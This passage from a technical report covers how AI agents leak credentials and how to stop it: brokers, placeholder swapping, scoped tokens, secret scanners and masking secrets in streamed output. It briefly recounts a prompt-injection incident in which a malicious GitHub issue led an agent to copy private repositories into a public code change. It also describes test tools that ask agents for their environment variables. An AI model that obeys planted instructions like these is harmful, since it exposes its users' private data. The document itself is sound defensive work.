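A single agent leaked in 43.2 percent of its final answers. With two agents, fewer final answers leaked, but the system as a whole leaked in 68.9 percent of runs. In 41.7 percent of the two-agent runs, the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory was not. That figure is a share of all two-agent runs, including those without a leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss. Such a check would miss about 60 percent of the runs that leaked.

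These rates do not apply directly to credentials. The private fields were mostly personal and business records, and 82 percent of the leaks the researchers classified were paraphrases, such as mentioning diabetes treatment instead of the diagnosis code. A model that passes on a key normally copies it exactly, so software can find it more easily. The five models also date from 2024. Sharing a patient's diagnosis with a second agent inside the same hospital system may break a data minimisation rule without revealing the diagnosis to any outsider.

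The rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without any attacks, messages between agents leaked in only 28 to 35 percent of runs. In the main experiment, attacks made little difference to how often these messages leaked. The rate was 69.3 percent without an attack and 66.3 percent with the strongest attacks, so the agents were apparently sharing too much even when not under attack.

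The most important result for a stream monitor comes from a smaller set of tasks, where a filter on the final answer reduced leaks in that answer from 48 percent to 1 percent. The leak rate in messages and memory stayed at 31 percent because the filter did not cover them. When the researchers put a similar filter on messages and memory in another test, leaks in those channels fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly where one agent needed information that the filter had removed. Filtering out keys might disrupt fewer tasks, since a second agent rarely needs to read one.

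Nobody seems to have run an equally large test with real credential formats. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes a lack of benchmarks for leakage under realistic development conditions. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) has a suitable design for one channel. The tester plants canaries in an agent's environment and gives the agent a tool whose documentation asks for the raw environment variables, which the task doesn't require. The tester then searches the arguments passed to the tool. The agent fails if they contain a canary, even if its answer to the user is correct. An operator could test every channel in the table the same way by planting a different canary on each route into the context and searching messages, logs and saved files after a typical day's work.

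### Letting a broker hold the key

A key that never enters the context cannot leak from it, and some agents have settings that help keep keys out. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can block its own access to chosen files and can give the commands it runs a placeholder instead of a credential. Another setting removes credentials from the environment of the programs Claude Code starts. This setting identifies credentials by their name or shape, so it misses a secret that has an ordinary name and looks like an ordinary word. It also leaves GitHub access tokens in place.

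If the agent has to use the key, another program can use it on the agent's behalf. Such a program is called a credential broker. With a broker, the courier example would work as follows:

1. An administrator stores the key in the broker and records the courier's web address next to it.
2. The agent's instructions mention a connector named "courier" and do not include the key.
3. The model asks to book a delivery through this connector.
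4. The broker checks that the request is going to the courier's address, adds the key and sends it.
5. The broker passes the courier's answer back to the agent.

The key is no longer in the `.env` file, so the old debugging line can't print it and the model can't copy it into a test or a message.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, which their own employer makes. They wrote down the expected result of each of 16 probes in advance. In the central probe, code inside the agent's sandbox sent GitHub a request without supplying a credential, and GitHub accepted it as coming from a logged-in user. The researchers then searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables, 12 file locations where programs often keep keys, and the request as the code had prepared it, but did not find the credential. They also sent requests to three websites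 that return whatever they receive, and the broker did not attach the credential to any of these requests.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have kept the credential away from other websites.

A second connector, for the economic data service FRED, also failed. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the broker was set up to send it in a request header, so FRED rejected the request. No key leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. Still, a broken connector could tempt a developer to paste the key into the chat to finish the task.

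The test was small, with sixteen probes and two connectors, and the company ran it on its own product. The researchers did not test what happens when a website redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls the service that receives the key. They also did not check how the broker encrypts its keys or keeps customers apart. The results are good evidence that code in this sandbox could not find the credential in the usual places, but not that the broker itself is secure. A broker is an attractive target because it holds many keys. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored for their hosted applications.

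Another risk is that the service receiving the real key may repeat it, for example in an error message. The key would then enter the context as a tool result after all. In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the broker removes credentials from responses before the agent receives them. It also limits what the agent can request, and an administrator can restrict a permission to one web address, one type of request and one data format. For remote commands, the broker runs the command itself from an approved template and checks that it has reached the right server. Each permission works only in the session for which the broker issued it, so a copy can't be used in another session.

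*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a simpler version for a healthcare company, in which a small proxy beside each agent adds the keys to outgoing requests. An audit of the company's agents had found keys in start-up scripts, in `.env` files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. With a proxy, the agent's container does not need any of those keys.

### Swapping in placeholders

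A broker protects only the keys stored in it, not a key that a user pastes into the chat or that a command prints. Placeholder substitution can cover these cases. Software on the user's machine scans all text on its way to the model, replaces each secret with a placeholder, and keeps a private list matching placeholders to secrets. When the model uses a placeholder in a command, the software puts the real value back before the command runs. The secret never reaches the provider or its logs.

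The form of the placeholder matters a great deal. A model that finds the word API_KEY where a key should be may conclude that the key is missing, or write a command that doesn't work. Xia and Park built a system, SlotGuard, that replaces each secret with a random string in the same format. It also shortens file paths in a way that keeps useful parts such as the file type. They gave four models the same 200 tasks with different kinds of replacement:

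| What the model received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The original text | 93.5–100% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% |
| Labels with the type of secret and a code | 20.5–38.5% |
| SlotGuard's replacements | 89.5–100% |

File paths played a large part in these tasks, so keys alone would probably produce smaller differences.

To test for leaks, Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. None leaked with SlotGuard, compared with 23.5 percent with the typed labels. The credentials that leaked were the 200 that appeared in separate pieces, none of which looked like a key by itself. Realistic replacements used alone leaked just as many. SlotGuard prevented these leaks by storing each protected value and checking for fragments of it later in the session.

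Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, had much less success with standard detection tools. They generated 300 configuration files and code snippets containing 730 made-up secrets. After redaction, 16.2 percent of the secrets still went out unchanged. The figure rises to 31.8 percent if partial leaks, meaning any surviving stretch of at least four characters, are included. Fixed patterns found keys with a strict format, such as Amazon's, but missed passwords.

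The best combination of methods tested reduced the share of secrets that reached the cloud unchanged to 3.6 percent. Most of this improvement came from a small model on the user's own machine, which answered three quarters of the requests without sending them to the cloud. In the remaining requests, redaction and rewriting still missed roughly one secret in seven. The 3.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide for a company whose requests are too difficult for a small local model.

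Each team wrote its own test data, so the difference between zero and 16.2 percent does not show that SlotGuard is the better detector. Both systems can replace only what they recognise, and Xia and Park do not promise complete detection. Of 24 deliberately difficult inputs, SlotGuard left one visible, the path to the administrator's private key file. A thief could not get in with the path alone, but would know where to look for the key. Redaction can also make answers worse. When Agyemang and colleagues had a small model compare answers to 50 of their secret-heavy prompts, it picked the answer to the unredacted version as better 80 percent of the time.

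An operator who uses realistic replacements for secrets also has to configure the stream monitor to recognize them. The replacements have the format of real keys, so the monitor will otherwise raise an alarm each time the model outputs one.

Restoring the real value needs rules too. Software that restores the key in every tool call would also restore it in the test file from the courier example, and the key would still end up in the repository. Worse, an injected instruction could make the model send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the software might replace it with the real key before it is sent. Xia and Park say that SlotGuard cannot stop theft by prompt injection. They designed it to keep secrets from a model provider that behaves correctly but may store what it receives.

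### Narrow, short-lived access tokens

If a credential leaks despite these measures, the damage depends on what it gives access to and for how long. Many services can issue an access token that works for an hour and covers a single repository or a single type of request. Someone who finds such a token in a log the next day can't use it. An attacker's script can still use it within the hour, so the narrow scope matters as much as the expiry.

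When one agent hands work to another, the second usually needs less access than the first. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker issues a new short-lived access token at each handover. An agent can add restrictions to a token but cannot remove any, because removing one would invalidate the broker's signature. The broker blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded against the default setup, including reusing a stolen token and taking over a second agent. An attacker who fully controls an agent can use only the access that agent was given. The broker was a prototype of about 160 lines, so the work demonstrates the principle more than it tests a finished product.

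Ganesan proposes to go further and tie each access token to a private key in the computer's secure hardware, so that a thief who copied the token could not use it on another machine. He has not built the full system yet. He also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of those servers, 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, which may work for months after a leak, while 8.5 percent used OAuth, the usual standard for issuing limited access tokens.

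### Misusing access without seeing the key

None of these methods stops an agent from doing harm with access it legitimately has. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, an attacker posted a malicious issue (a public discussion post) in a GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, followed its instructions, collected the contents of private repositories and published them in a proposed code change. It could do this because its access token covered every repository its user could reach.

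A broker would not have prevented this, because all the requests went to GitHub and the broker would have attached the credential to each of them. An access token that covered only the public repository would have kept the private ones safe.

Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding the broker. The score for users pasting secrets into prompts fell from 25 to 4, though the researchers seem to assume that users will switch to the broker and stop pasting. Prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, and connectors with too much access only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the order is plausible because a broker controls who holds the key, and a key with permission to delete files can still be used to delete them.

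The remaining protection has to come from limits on the agent's actions. In the courier example, the broker could refuse more than 50 bookings a day or any delivery to an address outside the customer list. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a person approve transfers of money, deletions, publication and similar steps, and that fixed rules outside the model check the rest. A stream monitor that searches for keys will not detect this kind of misuse, because no key appears in the text. The operator has to look for it in the broker's record of the agent's requests.

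## Recognising a credential in text

Brokers and placeholders don't prevent every leak, so operators also need software that finds secrets in the text a model generates. Suppose the internal assistant's answer contains four strings: a working GitHub access token, Amazon's sample identifier `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, the database password `Tulip-Anchor-47`, and a commit hash, which is a 40-character code for one saved version of a program. Only the access token and the password are secrets. Most detection methods get at least one of the four wrong, so products usually combine several methods.

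### Prefixes and fixed lengths

Most scanners start with regular expressions, which are patterns that software matches against text, such as `ghp_` followed by 36 letters or digits. Bifrost's *Secrets Detection* describes a gateway for model traffic that can apply 222 rules from the open-source scanner Gitleaks to prompts and answers. In the example, such rules would flag the access token but miss the password. They would also flag Amazon's sample unless they exempt it.

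Issuers now choose prefixes partly to help scanners. GitHub expected its prefixes alone to bring the false positive rate of its secret scanning down to 0.5 percent. Cloudflare (2026) introduced three prefixes, including `cfut_` for a user's access token. Its scanner can recognise the new credentials without nearby context such as the word "Authorization".

When a credential format has no distinctive prefix, scanners look for a keyword nearby, such as the provider's name. Many also ignore a match inside a longer string, because a long block of encoded data can contain almost any short sequence by chance. These measures reduce false alarms, but tuning a scanner for few false alarms often makes it miss more real secrets, as Semgrep's *Secrets Story* points out.

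Patterns also miss any format that nobody has written a rule for. Cloudflare's older credentials have no prefix, and according to Cloudflare's *Token formats* they still work. Companies issue access tokens for internal systems, usually in formats that no public scanner covers.

Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* summarises a study that the security vendor Hush Security published in September 2026. The study covered about 82,000 configuration files that coding agents use to connect to tools, all from public repositories. In 12 percent of the places where a credential belongs, the file contained the credential itself instead of a reference to it. Of those credentials, 55 percent had no format that a vendor would recognise, including 31 percent that Hush classed as access tokens for internal tool servers.

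Hush has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary scanning is not enough. It did not test whether any of the credentials worked, and it judged those without a vendor format by their names, length and randomness. GitHub also blocks many recognisable keys before developers can publish them, which may have raised the share of unrecognisable ones in the sample. Still, a monitor that relies on vendor formats alone would probably miss a large share of the credentials agents read from such files.

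Passwords are even harder to recognise, because many are chosen by people and have no fixed length or structure for a pattern to match. *Tales from the Git* (Lykousas and Patsakis, 2023) reports on 2.09 million different strings, collected from public code, that a trained model had classed as passwords. Only 425,071 of them, about a fifth, looked machine-generated, and people had chosen most of the rest.

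### Checksums

GitHub uses a standard formula called CRC32 for the six-character checksum at the end of its personal access tokens. The source code of KeyHog, an open-source scanner, shows how to check a token that begins with `ghp_`:

1. Remove the prefix and confirm that 36 letters or digits remain.
2. Compute the checksum of the first 30.
3. Compare the result with the last six.

The check runs offline. A random string of the right length would pass about once in 57 billion attempts, so the check is very good at rejecting keys a model has invented. It would probably have rejected all 101 of the plausible GitHub tokens in Nie and colleagues' experiment, none of which was real. But it can't show that a token still works. It also rejects a memorised token with one wrong character, so an operator should still compare rejected strings with the company's own records.

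Other issuers have adopted the same approach. Access tokens for npm, a large library of JavaScript packages, used to look like UUIDs, the random identifiers that programs assign to many harmless things. GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format* describes a new format that adds a prefix and a checksum and increases the random part from 128 to 178 bits. Cloudflare's new credentials also end in a CRC32 checksum.

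A scanner should verify checksums only in formats known to have them. The Apache Software Foundation's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ* suggests that GitHub's later token types may lack the checksum, or may use a variant that outsiders cannot compute. A scanner that required a valid checksum in every GitHub token would then reject real ones.

### Randomness

Scanners often use Shannon entropy to find random-looking strings without a known format. It measures how evenly the characters in a string are distributed. If pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by its i-th distinct character, the entropy in bits per character is

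H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

*Rare Not Random* discusses the password `U@kkf8fo!!`, which has ten characters. Four of them occur once, so each has a share of 0.1. The letters k and f and the exclamation mark occur twice, so each has a share of 0.2. Since −log₂ 0.1 is log₂ 10 and −log₂ 0.2 is log₂ 5, the result is

H = 4 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 3 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 = 1.33 + 1.39 = 2.72

Gitleaks uses an entropy threshold of 3.5 bits for secrets without a known format, so it would discard this password, as it would any ten-character string. Entropy is highest when all the characters are different, and it then equals log₂ of the length. The maximum is about 3.3 bits for 10 characters and 4.3 for 20, and a string needs at least 12 characters to reach 3.5. A hexadecimal string can't exceed 4 bits at any length, because it can contain only 16 different characters. One threshold therefore doesn't suit all lengths or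 kinds of string.

Long harmless strings, however, easily score high enough to be flagged. The variable name `database_connection_timeout` scores 3.53, Amazon's sample identifier 3.68, and a typical commit hash about 3.7. `Tulip-Anchor-47` scores 3.77 because nearly all of its 15 characters are different, even though it consists of two words and a number. A threshold of 3.5 would flag all four strings in the example, two of them wrongly.

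Lower entropy thresholds catch more short secrets but cause more false alarms. *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* describes how LiteLLM, another gateway, scans requests before they reach the model, using a threshold of 3.0 for two common encodings. A string of eight different characters reaches that threshold. The page also explains how to switch detectors off if developers complain that masking makes answers worse.

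A newer filter uses a tokenizer instead and flags strings with few characters per token. *Rare Not Random* compares the two filters on CredData, a collection of labelled strings from public code repositories. It reports precision, the share of flagged strings that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that the filter flags.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of at least 3.5 | 21.1% | 70.4% |
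| Fewer than 2.5 characters per token | 57.3% | 98.6% |
| Entropy, ignoring strings with several ordinary words | 76.6% | 67.1% |
| Characters per token, ignoring strings with several ordinary words | 80.4% | 95.8% |

The filters ran on strings that the dataset's creators had already picked out, so the recall figures don't count secrets that a scanner would fail to extract. The tokenizer would probably miss passwords made of ordinary words, such as `Tulip-Anchor-47`, and the word filter certainly would. Text in a language that the tokenizer handles poorly also breaks into short tokens, which could cause false alarms.

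### Matching secrets the operator already holds

An operator can also search answers for the company's own secrets. In the example, this finds the database password without flagging Amazon's sample or the commit hash. It finds the GitHub token only if the company has that token on record. The list of secrets can come from the credential broker and the company's configuration files, and the software can add any secret it detects in the current conversation's context.

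Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested a similar idea on 100 synthetic résumés. The software was given each applicant's name to search for, and used fixed patterns to find phone numbers, addresses and other structured data. It removed 800 of 900 personal details, taking a median of 0.20 milliseconds per résumé. The 100 it missed were the names of applicants' references, which were neither on a list nor in a recognisable format. Adding a name-recognition model caught those too, with a median time of 13 to 38 milliseconds. The score was perfect partly because the résumés all followed one template. In credential detection, the equivalent of the references' names is passwords that the operator has never seen.

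Exact matching fails if the model changes the secret. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses a test set of altered copies, including secrets that are Base64-encoded, reversed, written with lookalike characters, copied only in part or revealed a little at a time over many turns. A monitor can undo some changes before it searches, for example by removing spaces and decoding Base64. Betterleaks, the successor to Gitleaks, decodes secrets encoded two or three times, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. No list of such changes is complete, and a key may also arrive split between chunks.

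Short passwords can cause false alarms. If the password is `summer`, the monitor will raise an alarm whenever the assistant uses that word. The operator can require a clue nearby, such as the word "password", but changing the password would be better.

The monitor can store keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that nobody can compute without a separate key, because a plain list of every company secret would also make it an attractive target. It then hashes every stretch of the answer that is as long as one of the secrets and compares the results with the stored hashes. For an answer of 800 characters and secrets of ten different lengths, the hashing takes fewer than 8,000 short computations.

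### Classifiers and language models

Trained models can use the surrounding words to find secrets that have no fixed format. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that labels each token of a text as harmless or as one of eight kinds of private information, including secrets. It can run on a laptop, so the text doesn't have to leave the company. On the CredData dataset, it correctly labelled 96.5 percent of the tokens in real secrets, and 74.7 percent of the tokens it labelled as secret were part of a real secret.

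It was less successful at finding exactly where each secret begins and ends. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 for tokens but only 0.62 for complete secrets. This matters for masking, because a mask that starts two characters late leaves the first two characters of the secret visible.

The model depends heavily on context. In a test with short synthetic sentences, it found 36.1 percent of secrets that stood alone, 70.8 percent when a clue such as "my API key is" came before the secret, and 41.6 percent when the clue came after it. In source code, a variable name usually comes before the value, which may explain the model's much higher recall on CredData. A monitor scanning a stream may have to decide before a later clue arrives.

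De Bourcy and colleagues say the model may miss new credential formats and secrets broken up by punctuation, and may wrongly flag hashes, placeholders and sample credentials. Recall was 63.1 percent when they put unusual spaces into private information of all kinds. Operators can adjust the model towards higher precision or higher recall without retraining it.

A general language model can also judge whether strings flagged by a simpler scanner are real secrets. Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, used 761 regular expressions to extract possible secrets from GitHub users' reports of software problems. They then gave each one to a model, along with 200 characters of surrounding text. GPT-4o reached a precision of 59.3 percent with instructions alone and 70.5 percent with a few worked examples, with recall above 90 percent in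 both cases.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples helped more than using a larger model. Qwen-7B reached 94.8 percent precision and 94.1 percent recall, and the much smaller CodeBERT was only about two points behind. But when Ahmed and colleagues tried their method on 178 other repositories, the F1 score fell from 94.5 percent on the original data to 81.6 percent. An operator should expect a similar drop on new text.

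A judge model takes longer to run than pattern matching, so it is better for rechecking a few suspicious strings than for scanning everything. If the judge runs on another company's servers, each check sends that company the possible secret.

### Asking the provider

Software has to contact the provider to find out whether a key works, because none of these methods shows that. Semgrep's example sends a GitHub access token with a request for account information. GitHub returns a 200 response code if it accepts the token and 401 if it does not. Betterleaks lets the author of each detection rule define such a check.

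If the provider accepts the key, the key works, but a rejected key may still work because it needs a second part that the scanner did not find, or because the provider accepts it only from the company's own network. The check is a login attempt, so it is only for keys that the company owns or has permission to test.

Live checks are also slow compared with the stream. At the assumed speed, the model generates a 40-character credential in a quarter of a second, and a request to a distant server can take just as long. So it is safer to mask the string first, then use the live check to decide how urgently somebody needs to respond.

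### What the comparisons measure

The table shows results for scanners and classifiers on three collections of text.

| Text | Detector | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CredData (public code repositories) | Gitleaks | 52.5% | 24.4% | Biringa and Kul |
| | detect-secrets | 14.1% | 38.1% | Biringa and Kul |
| | CredSweeper | 91.6% | 80.7% | Biringa and Kul |
| | Betterleaks | 91.3% | 87.3% | *Rare Not Random* |
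| | OpenAI Privacy Filter (by token) | 74.7% | 96.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Web traffic of one organisation | TruffleHog | 89.9% | 35.9% | Gorijala |
| | SecretFinder | 4.3% | 31.8% | Gorijala |
| | SecretSifter | 86.8% | 79.8% | Gorijala |
| GitHub issue reports | Regular expressions | 6.8% | 100% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| | GPT-4o with examples | 70.5% | 92.9% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| | Fine-tuned Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 94.1% | Ahmed and colleagues |

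All of these comparisons come from people who have their own detector, and figures from different groups are not comparable. Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, took their figures for existing scanners from CredData's published results, so those figures may not reflect the scanners' current versions. Biringa and Kul count 4,583 real credentials in CredData, while the Betterleaks test has 12,374, so the two tests did not use the same set of secrets.

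Biringa and Kul also report 99.8 percent precision and 97.5 percent recall for their own classifier. But it sorts strings into eight types of credential and has no category for harmless text. Assigning a known credential to the right type is much easier than finding 4,583 credentials in 19 million lines.

The web traffic results come from *SecretSifter* (2026), in which Gorijala tests his own tool of that name. His test set has 198 values from a single organisation, and he knew which kinds of credential occurred there when he wrote some of the tool's rules. The values include 40 identifiers that are not secrets by themselves and 37 blocks of encrypted settings that only his tool could decrypt. When he gave four other scanners six extra rules for formats in this data, the best of the four scanners performed about as well as SecretSifter on the unencrypted values. This suggests that operators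 may gain more from writing rules for their own company's formats than from changing scanners. Running two scanners together can still leave gaps. The security company Apiiro found that two common ones both missed 215 of 1,122 files.

Regular expressions reached 100 percent recall on issue reports because Ahmed and colleagues used them to find the candidates for the dataset. Any secret that no expression matched is therefore missing from the data.

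Some comparisons give only accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct. *Argus* (2025) reports 57.7 percent for TruffleHog, 61.9 percent for Gitleaks and 69.1 percent for SpectralOps. Accuracy depends heavily on how much harmless material the test contains. Seven scanners in Biringa and Kul's table are 99.9 percent accurate, including one that found less than 1 percent of the secrets.

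The most serious limitation is that researchers built most of these datasets from source code and other repository files, not from model replies. In code, a secret usually appears in quotation marks after a variable name, but a model may put it in the middle of a sentence or a table. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about agent skills, where credentials can appear in written instructions and printed output that existing detectors were not designed to cover. Model replies also contain many more placeholders, documentation samples and invented keys.

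The closest evidence comes from *WildCode Revisited*, which searched real ChatGPT conversations for secrets. Regular expressions flagged 1,380 conversations, but many of the matches were placeholders the model had written for users to replace. A classifier narrowed the set to 209 conversations, and a manual check found real secrets in 111 of them. That is about 8 percent of the conversations first flagged and 53 percent of those the classifier kept. The classifier had scored 99.7 percent on synthetic data. Its recall on the real conversations is unknown, because the researchers did not report checking the ones it discarded.

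### Rare secrets and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if secrets are rare. Suppose a service generates a million replies a day and 100 of them contain a secret. A detector with 90 percent recall finds 90 of those 100. The number of false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless replies it flags.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
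|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The same detector would have much higher precision in a coding assistant where one reply in 100 contains a secret. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, it would raise 9,000 true alarms and about 4,950 false ones, for a precision of 65 percent. A precision figure from one service therefore doesn't apply to another.

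Vendors also use similar terms for different things. GitHub's 0.5 percent is probably the share of alarms that are false, which would mean a precision of 99.5 percent. The fine-tuned Qwen-7B wrongly flagged 46 of 7,235 harmless strings, or 0.6 percent, but those strings had already matched regular expressions for secrets. Most replies contain no such string, so the rate per reply would be lower.

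The false-alarm rate matters when choosing between masking a string and stopping the response. If a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent ends every response it flags, about 5,000 people a day lose part of a harmless answer. If it masks the string instead, they lose only that value. Masking can still do damage, for example if the value is a commit hash in a command that an agent is about to run, but it usually does much less harm than cutting off the answer.

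Interrupting a response therefore makes sense mainly when the alarm is almost certainly right, such as an exact match with a long random key on the company's list. It is most useful when more secrets are likely to follow, such as when the model has started copying out a settings file. Masking is better for matches from patterns and classifiers. High entropy alone is such weak evidence that it may be best to record the alarm and let the text through. Bifrost supports all three responses but blocks by default, so an operator who turns on its full set of rules should check the false-alarm rate first.

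### Measuring both rates on real traffic

To measure the false-alarm rate, an operator can run the detector on real replies without changing them. Bifrost has a detect-only mode for this and can limit the scan to a chosen percentage of traffic. Reviewers then label the alarms, or a random sample if there are too many. Labelling 400 alarms gives an estimate of precision to within about five percentage points. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless replies. The reviewers will see real secrets, so their records need the same protection as the secrets.

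Confirming that a detector has a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless text. If it raises no false alarms on n harmless replies, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The benign test set in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* has 1,000 prompts, so even a perfect result would show only that the rate is below 0.3 percent. At a million replies a day, a rate just under that would still produce nearly 3,000 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 replies without a false alarm.

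Recall is harder to measure, because a missed secret doesn't raise an alarm. In the example service, a reviewer reading random replies would find one secret in every 10,000. A more practical method is to copy real replies into a test environment, insert canaries and count how many the detector finds. The canaries should include passwords and internal access tokens as well as well-known formats, and should appear in prose, code, tables and tool calls. If the detector finds 90 out of 100, its recall for secrets like these is probably between 83 and 94 percent.

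The canaries have to look real to the detector. An access token with an invalid checksum, or a key that contains the word "dummy", tests the rules for ignoring fakes rather than the rules for finding credentials. Bifrost's allowlist skips any detected value that contains one of the operator's chosen words, so an entry such as "test" would also make it skip every Stripe key that begins with `sk_test_`.

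Canaries test the detector only on the kinds of secret that the tester thought of. To look for other kinds, the operator can run a second detector with much looser settings on the same replies and have reviewers label a sample of the strings that only the second detector flagged. Any real secrets in the sample are ones the first detector missed, and they show which rules to add.

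## Masking a credential that arrives in pieces

A detector that works on complete text can miss a key in a stream, because the server may split the key between chunks. The AWS documentation page *Manage access keys for IAM users* gives the sample identifier `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, whose format is AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Suppose one chunk ends with `AKIAIOSFOD` and the next begins with `NN7EXAMPLE`. A monitor that scans each chunk alone detects neither part, because the first has too few characters after the prefix and the second has no prefix. It sends both chunks, and the client joins them into the complete identifier.

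GitLab, a software development platform, had this fault in the program that hides secrets in its job logs. According to GitLab's *Continuous masking of masked variables above 4KiB*, the old program sometimes revealed a whole secret, depending on how a log line was divided between writes. The divisions varied unpredictably, so the same secret could be hidden in one log and visible in another.

### How much text to withhold

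Let L be the length of the pattern, which is 20 for the identifier. Once the monitor has masked every complete match in the text so far, at most L − 1 characters of any unfinished match have arrived, and they are the last characters of the text. So the monitor can safely send everything except the last L − 1 characters, in this case 19. If it withheld only 18, the identifier's first letter would appear on the screen when its 19th character arrived.

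L has to include every character the rule checks. Many rules ignore a match inside a longer string, so the monitor also has to check the character after the identifier. L is therefore 21, and the holdback is 20. With several patterns, the longest one sets the holdback.

vLLM, widely used software for running language models, applies the same rule for another purpose. Its users can choose stop strings, which end the answer when the model generates them. To keep these strings out of the answer, vLLM withholds one character fewer than the longest stop string has, and sends the remaining text when the answer ends.

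At the assumed speed of 320 characters of prose per second, holding back 19 characters delays the text on the screen by 0.06 seconds, and holding back the 39 needed for a GitHub access token delays it by 0.12 seconds. The delay stays the same throughout a long answer, and the text catches up at the end.

### Withholding only what could begin a secret

Most of those 19 characters are harmless. If the text so far ends in "on Tuesday", no ending of it could be the start of an AWS identifier, and the monitor can send it all. If the text ends in "AKI", the monitor has to keep only those three letters. A better method is therefore to withhold the longest ending that could still grow into a secret. For one pattern of fixed length, it looks like this:

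```
held = ""

for each chunk:
    held = held + chunk
    while held contains a complete match:
        send the text before the match
        send "[MASKED]"
        held = the text after the match
    keep = longest ending of held that could begin a match
    send everything in held before keep
    held = keep

when the answer ends:
    send held
```

The table traces the pseudocode for an answer in four chunks. Quotation marks show where the spaces are.

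| New chunk | Held text plus chunk | Sent | Still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ID is AKI" | "The ID is AKI" | "The ID is " | "AKI" |
| "AIOSFODNN7" | "AKIAIOSFODNN7" | Nothing | "AKIAIOSFODNN7" |
| "EXAMPLE. A" | "AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE. A" | "[MASKED]. " | "A" |
| " backup exists." | "A backup exists." | "A backup exists." | Nothing |

The only harmless text the monitor held back was one capital A, for one chunk. A rule without a prefix, such as one that matches any 40 random-looking characters, delays more text because almost any word could be the start of a match. Even then, the monitor can usually release each word when the space after it arrives.

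Software for running models uses both methods. One version of a Rust library documented on docs.rs holds back a partly matched stop string and sends everything before it. A later version, *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, instead holds back a fixed window as long as the longest stop string, which is one byte more than necessary but does no harm.

When a possible match fails, the held text can still contain the start of another one. The documentation for PCRE2, a regular expression library, gives the example of a pattern that matches 1234 or 3789. The text "ABC123" ends in a possible start of 1234. If the next chunk is "7890", that match fails, but the 3 from the first chunk is the start of 3789. PCRE2 has a mode that continues an unfinished match without keeping the earlier text, and in that mode it misses 3789. The pseudocode finds it because it searches the held "123" again together with the new chunk.

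Matches can also overlap. In `AKIAKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, a stray "AKI" comes before the identifier. The first 20 characters fit the pattern, so the pseudocode would mask those and send "PLE", the end of the real identifier. Buildkite's secret masker avoids this by treating overlapping matches as one stretch of text and replacing all of it, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev.

The last step of the pseudocode is risky too. If the answer reaches its length limit after 38 characters of a 40-character GitHub token, the monitor sends all 38 because it has not found a complete match. The reader can compute the two missing characters because they belong to the checksum. Buildkite's masker also releases incomplete matches at the end of a stream. For model output, it is safer to mask held text when the stream ends if that text contains a credential's prefix and more than a few of the characters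 that follow.

### Secrets without a fixed length

Some patterns set a minimum length but no maximum. Suppose a rule looks for `sk-` followed by at least 20 letters or digits, and a chunk ends after the first 25 of a key's 48 letters and digits. The text already matches, but if the monitor masks it and keeps no record of the match, the other 23 will arrive in the next chunk without the prefix, and the monitor will send them unmasked.

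PCRE2 can report a partial match and where it starts, so the monitor can withhold the text from that point on. In the example, the "soft" setting reports a complete match, while the "hard" setting reports a partial match because more characters could still extend it. The documentation recommends the hard setting for text that arrives in segments.

The hard setting also returns an earlier partial match instead of a later complete one. This matters when a connection string that is still arriving contains a complete access token. Masking the token and sending the text before it, as the pseudocode does, would release the first part of the connection string.

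Some patterns depend on text before the match, such as the word "password". The monitor can send that text but has to keep a copy for the next scan. PCRE2 cannot always report how many characters to keep, so the operator should allow a generous number.

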